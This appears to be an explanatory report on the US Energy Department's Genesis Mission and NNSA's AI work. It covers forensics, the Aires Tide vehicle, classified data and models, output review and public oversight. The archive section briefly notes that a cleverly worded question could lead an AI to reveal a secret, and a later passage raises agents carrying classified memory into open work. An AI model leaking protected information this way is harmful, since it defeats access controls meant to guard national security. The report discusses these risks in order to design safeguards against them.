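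Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was warning particularly about using AI to judge actual or potential attacks, and the warning applies strongly to forensics. The department wants fast attribution so that adversaries will expect "decisive American retribution". A wrong answer could therefore lead the US to retaliate against the wrong country.

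The official response to over-reliance is mostly to show people the uncertainty, through confidence scores and risk estimates. That helps if the scores are accurate, meaning that answers marked 90% certain are right about nine times in ten. Checking this is hard for nuclear attacks because there are almost no real cases. NNSA can use old test debris and simulated incidents, but a real attack might resemble neither. People also have less time to question an answer when the aim is to respond within hours.

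No published challenge gives AI authority over nuclear launch. Lin said that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants this. Williams wrote that decisions on using nuclear weapons belong to the President alone, and that AI can support human decision-makers but never replace them. The emergency response entry includes the phrase "embedding AI into critical decision loops", but it concerns threat assessment and response. AI could still influence a decision to retaliate through the evidence it gives officials.

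### Aires Tide

NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide on 24 June and called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". It is a cone-shaped vehicle, 11 feet tall at full size, that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. In May, scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. NNSA said the laboratories and its Kansas City plant developed the vehicle 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing would allow.

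The team dropped two smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon and recovered one. Sandia dropped one of them, at half scale, on 19 May, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. A fall from a balloon is far slower and cooler than a missile warhead's return from space, so the drops mainly tested whether the vehicle was stable and its instruments worked. The full-size version went on display on the National Mall in Washington.

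In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described how the team connected an AI model to its simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that would hold the payload in place without overheating, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. AI also helped position sensors and other components. Engineers would otherwise have had to set up and evaluate each design themselves. This example of AI in engineering is more convincing than NNSA's general claims about faster discovery.

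The team 3D-printed the full-size body as seven nested pieces in less than six days. Sandia says that printing the pieces together, instead of one at a time, cut time and cost significantly. Turner said that standard manufacturing would have taken "forever". Outside companies could not print the body at the size and speed the team needed.

NNSA has not said which earlier vehicle it used as the baseline for its figures, or whether the cost includes staff and computer time. Sandia gives the same 15-fold cost saving, but says the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is about five times faster rather than NNSA's seven. NNSA may have been comparing a different part of the process. Turner said the team has data for such comparisons, so the agency could presumably settle the question.

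It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. A useful comparison would be a vehicle designed without AI but made on the same printer. Faster computers would have helped with or without AI, and the two that the team used, Venado and El Capitan, are older than the Mission. The model is too, if the "OpenAI Version 3" in SIGNAL Media's list of tools is o3. The project began in October 2025, a month before the executive order. Aires Tide is therefore good evidence that the laboratories can combine their existing tools, but weak evidence of what Genesis has added.

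Sandia describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that is not for production. A warhead would take much longer, because it contains a nuclear explosive and the laboratories have to certify that it will work. Even on this simpler project, Turner said, getting the laboratories and the plant to communicate and share their design files was harder than the engineering.

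## Openness and secrecy on a shared platform

The file-sharing problems on Aires Tide arose inside NNSA's own complex. The Genesis Mission aims to connect far more people, including companies, other agencies and foreign allies, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission*.

Classification protects information by keeping networks apart and limiting each person's access to what their job requires. An AI model, by contrast, usually becomes more useful with more data, partly because it can find connections that nobody noticed when the data was in separate files. But the government may want to keep some of those connections secret. Combining more data on the Platform therefore makes it more valuable to both researchers and spies.

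Keeping everything apart would also have drawbacks. In *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, Foster (2026) endorses the view that AI for science depends on sharing, governing and trusting data at scale, as well as on good models. He has an interest in this argument because he was writing for Globus, a service that moves research data between institutions, but the argument is reasonable.

### Who may use the Platform

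The executive order does not exempt the Platform from any classification rule. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary of Energy to provide "secure access to appropriate datasets", including open, proprietary and government data, and synthetic data that the department's computers generate. Access must comply with classification, privacy and intellectual property protections. The Platform as a whole must also meet standards for classification, cybersecurity and the security of its suppliers.

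The department must set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside users' access to data, models and computers, including compliance with export controls. It must also create procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization". However, the order calls for student placements with access to the Platform and, where appropriate, international collaboration, so the department presumably cannot limit access to people with security clearances.

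Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, pointed out that the order did not settle who could use the Platform, how the department would vet them, or whether it would serve science broadly or only national security priorities. An executive order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act, so a researcher with a Platform account still cannot open Restricted Data without a clearance and a need to know.

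So far the department has avoided much of the conflict by funding the two kinds of work separately. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's slide deck *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) traces the Mission's topics to 134 proposals from late 2024. A first review kept 33, nine of them from NNSA. After these were merged and narrowed further, the March 2026 funding call had 21 topics, none of them an NNSA challenge.

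Gil, the Mission's director, has mostly talked about bringing more people in. In November 2026 he described his vision of an "Internet of Science" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He said that everything his team had done was meant "to bring all the stakeholders to the table" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The Mission's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to about 70.

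The comparison with the internet suits open science better than weapons work. The internet became valuable because almost anyone could connect to it, but a classified network must keep most people out to stay secure. Gil has no authority over NNSA's weapons programme, so his remarks do not set policy for it.

### Digitising an old test report

Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort". NNSA's oldest data is an extreme case because much of it exists only as notes, printed pages and photographs. In February 2026 the Department of Energy proposed an AI system to digitise these records, although the July list no longer had a separate entry for it. A hypothetical typed report on a 1960s underground test, with tables, drawings and an S/RD stamp, can illustrate how secrecy would affect the work.

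Staff would first decide whether the report was valuable enough to scan early. The scan would be classified at the same level as the paper, however old the report. The scanner's operator would need a Q clearance, which the department requires for Secret Restricted Data, and the scanner would need to be on a classified system. NNSA could not upload the pages to an ordinary commercial service.

Next, AI would extract the text and tables and turn the drawings into three-dimensional shapes for simulations. Some of this information might be harmless, such as the weather on the day of the test. But the department's classification rule, Part 1045, does not require authors to mark each paragraph of a Restricted Data document, so the software might have only one marking for the whole document. The safe choice is to apply that marking to everything the software extracts. A cleared weapons scientist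 could then see the weather record, but a university researcher could not until an authorised person had reviewed it.

The software would then label the material with details such as date, place and project, so that people could find it. Labels are most useful when many people can search them, but a label can itself reveal sensitive information, for example by linking a named test to a particular weapon. NNSA might need a full catalogue for cleared staff and a much more limited one for everyone else.

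The scientific benefit would come from linking archived reports to test results and to one another. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told Scientific American that there is "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody has found. A designer could ask which past tests resemble a current problem. The answer might draw on dozens of documents, so deciding who may see it would be harder than deciding who may see any one of them.

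Finally, the report would go into a central archive with access controls that work "across classification levels". The software should check a user's permissions before the AI reads anything. If the AI reads the whole archive and then decides what to leave out, a mistake or a cleverly worded question could cause it to reveal a secret. Checking first is safer, but two scientists with different access could get different answers to the same question, and the one with less access might not know that anything was missing.

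A solution would be useful beyond the archive, because the February challenges on emergency response, weapon design and production, and proliferation also require systems that work across classification boundaries.

### Facts that become secret in combination

Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined, and government rules have long accounted for this. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 to govern ordinary secrets, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. Restricted Data is "born secret", so it is classified without an official having to decide first.

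The best-known dispute over publishing nuclear weapons information began in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland wrote it without a security clearance, using unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

AI could do this kind of assembly much faster, and a model on the open side of the Platform could, in principle, work out a secret from unclassified data alone. Separating the networks does not prevent this, so someone has to consider what datasets reveal together before joining them. The Genesis order requires the department to track the origin of its first data and models, which would help a reviewer. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand datasets make 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups.

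### Models trained on Restricted Data

If NNSA trained a language model on the old test report, the model might repeat passages word for word, even though it would not store the report as readable text. A model that has learned to answer design questions is also useful to an adversary, whether or not it can reproduce its sources.

The legal definition of Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons, which seems broad enough to include a model trained on such data. Executive Order 13526, which governs other classified information, similarly requires anyone "generating in new form" information that is already classified to carry over the old markings. The order was written with documents in mind, but a cautious laboratory would classify a model's weights at least as highly as the most highly classified file used in training. The Genesis order requires outside users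 of its models to follow classification rules, but it sets no rule for when training makes a model classified.

This would make trained models hard to share. A laboratory could not send one back to a commercial developer for improvement or put it on the open part of the Platform. If NNSA trained one model on data from many weapons projects, it might have to restrict the model to the few people entitled to see all of that data.

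It would probably be better to have the model look up old test reports when someone asks a question than to train it on them. NNSA could then check permissions for each document and remove a file if necessary. However, the model's answers may have less depth than those of a model trained on the whole archive.

Other methods offer only limited help. For microelectronics, the February list suggests federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The old reports would stay where they are, but the changes would need review too because they can contain traces of the data. Synthetic data has a similar problem, since the output of a secret weapons simulation could itself be Restricted Data.

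### Reviewing what a model writes

Within a classified network, a laboratory can treat everything a model writes as Secret Restricted Data, so nobody has to review each answer. But when a scientist wants to take an answer out, perhaps to publish a finding about a material or send instructions to a supplier, a trained reviewer has to compare the text with official classification guidance. Because a model can write far more than a person, reviewers could easily fall behind.

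AI could help by sorting the easy cases, but wrongly releasing a page is more serious than wrongly withholding it, because NNSA can reverse only the withholding.

AI agents would create more material to review. According to the slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a Genesis working meeting on agents recommended keeping a record of every serious run, including the agent's plans, the data it used, its errors and any human corrections. This would help a reviewer trace where an answer came from, but if the run involved secret data, the record would probably be secret too.

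The same recommendations call lasting memory the "most urgent platform need", so that agents can use lessons from earlier work. If an agent carried its memory of a classified task into an open one, that would be a serious leak. But the recommendations say that rules should limit what each memory covers, and separate networks would make an accidental transfer much less likely.

### What can move between the two sides

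Moving information and software from the open side to the classified side is fairly easy. Los Alamos brought in OpenAI's model weights, and the laboratories can import published research, open data and software after security checks. Anything going the other way needs a classification review. NNSA's secret work can therefore use much more from the open part of the Mission than it can contribute.

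Open and classified research can use the same software while keeping their data apart. For example, URSA, the research agent on Venado, was also listed at the working meeting as an agent system that a common interface on the Platform could support. NNSA could also benefit from work on one of the open competition's 21 topics, which covers protecting model weights, tracking data and securing the decisions of automated laboratories.

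People also move between open and secret research. A scientist can follow every publication rule and still choose an open experiment because of something learned in secret work. This makes it difficult to say exactly how much each kind of research has contributed to the other.

The laboratories also depend on universities for new staff. NNSA's Academic Programs pay for university research and student training in fields the laboratories need. They received $115 million in 2025 and $100 million in 2026, but NNSA requested nothing for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*. Livermore's share fell from $4.7 million to $1 million and then to zero, according to the department's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

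This looks like a cut rather than a transfer to another programme. NNSA plans for the money to return under the same heading, with $26 million in 2028, $46 million in 2029 and $66 million in each of the next two years, which would not normally happen after a permanent transfer. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* explains that the new Rapid and Advanced Capabilities programme combines four existing activities, but its description of the research programmes has no similar note about Academic Programs. Some of the work could still continue elsewhere, and NNSA plans to spend $9.5 million of its weapons budget on a separate graduate fellowship.

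Congress may not agree to the cut. Wilkinson reported that, as of 23 November, Congress had not passed the 2027 appropriations and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

### Dangerous results from open science

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, argues that open science on the Platform can be dangerous too. Much of the research the department wants to accelerate is "dual use", meaning it has civilian and military applications. He told Scientific American that work on particle accelerators and advanced factories would have other uses, and that research in synthetic biology could reveal ways to make biological weapons. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to manipulate dangerous pathogens.

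No biological result is "born secret", so an official would have to decide to classify a dangerous one. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A dangerous discovery could therefore first appear on the open side of the platform, where many users could see it, before anyone recognised the danger.

Sokhansanj suggests using some of the Mission's resources to fund countermeasures and better cybersecurity to stop hackers from stealing secrets and breakthroughs. Countermeasures have the advantage of helping even if a dangerous method leaks. For decisions about whether to publish risky results, he and Arnold want the government to update its oversight of dual-use research. When they wrote in December 2025, the government had not finished several biosafety changes that the President had ordered in May, including a replacement for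 a withdrawn policy on research with dangerous pathogens.

Better rules for federally funded research would not fully cover private research. Sokhansanj and Arnold ask what happens when a private scientist combines a federal model with experiments in an independent laboratory, or when a company builds its own version of the Platform. The department can require users of its models to follow safety rules, but it has much less control over systems that other people own. Sokhansanj was warning about future research and did not point to a dangerous result that Genesis had already produced.

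### What the public can check

Tri-Valley CAREs, the watchdog group near Livermore, wants the department and the laboratory to disclose the scope, funding, locations, contractors and infrastructure needs of the laboratory's Genesis projects before they go ahead, along with any connections to classified or nuclear weapons programmes. It also asks how much electricity and water new computers would use, and whether the work would affect cleanup of contaminated land.

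The group argues that AI could make outside review harder. Public oversight relies on documents such as safety analyses and environmental reports, but AI-assisted decisions may depend on secret data, proprietary software and model outputs that the public cannot see. The problem applies even when nothing is classified, because a company can refuse to reveal how its model works.

Tri-Valley CAREs is less convincing when it infers that most of Livermore's AI work relates to weapons from the fact that weapons account for about 89% of the laboratory's requested 2027 budget. The ten open projects that Livermore leads are civilian, but they could benefit weapons work, so it is reasonable to ask how the two are connected.

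The official reason for secrecy is that NNSA has to deny adversaries "weapons-usable material, technology, and expertise", in the words of the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request for nonproliferation. That is a strong reason to protect weapon designs but a weak one to withhold total costs, the names of most contractors or a computer's water use. NNSA already publishes budgets for individual warheads, including a $1.1 billion request for the W93 in 2027.

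NNSA's budget documents also include a figure for AI. According to the Department of Energy, the extra money NNSA received under a 2025 law included $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". The law predates the Genesis Mission, so the $115 million is not a Genesis budget, but its publication shows that NNSA can disclose such a total without exposing a weapon design.

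Connections to weapons work are harder to disclose, because specifying which civilian model helped which warhead could reveal a weakness that designers were trying to fix. NNSA could publish a general description and give Congress the details in a classified annex. It already does something similar for the Uranium Processing Facility, a plant under construction in Tennessee. Because Congress requires it, NNSA publishes the plant's $10.35 billion cost, its planned completion in January 2032 and the reasons for delays, including its own over-optimistic planning. It also notes where more technical information is available at a higher classification.

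The Genesis order requires the Secretary to send the President a yearly report on the Platform, its users, its results and its partnerships, with the first due by 24 November 2026. It does not require the Secretary to publish the report or send it to Congress.

In February the Department of Energy said that digitising NNSA's historic records would "enhance transparency and accountability in nuclear stewardship". It could do so for cleared scientists and auditors, who could search records now stored in boxes. The public would benefit only if NNSA then declassified some of them, which the department did not promise. A searchable archive could speed up declassification, but it would also make it easier to spot combinations of information that need to stay secret.

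The public relies on government staff to oversee work it cannot see. For 2027, NNSA requested funding for 1,992 federal employees to oversee about 60,000 contractor employees, or roughly one for every 30. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, writes that in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security. GAO also found that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently gained through hiring.

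GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) had already found a shortage, with NNSA's planned staffing about 200 positions below the level identified in the agency's own 2020 study. Guarding nuclear material is a different job from checking AI, so the latest finding does not show that anyone is neglecting Genesis. But classified AI projects will need federal staff who understand both the technology and the weapons work, and NNSA will have to find them while it is short of people for older duties. Its 2027 budget request would increase spending on federal salaries and expenses by 10%, though NNSA plans to use attrition and reductions to make room for "limited, targeted growth" in staff for weapons modernisation.
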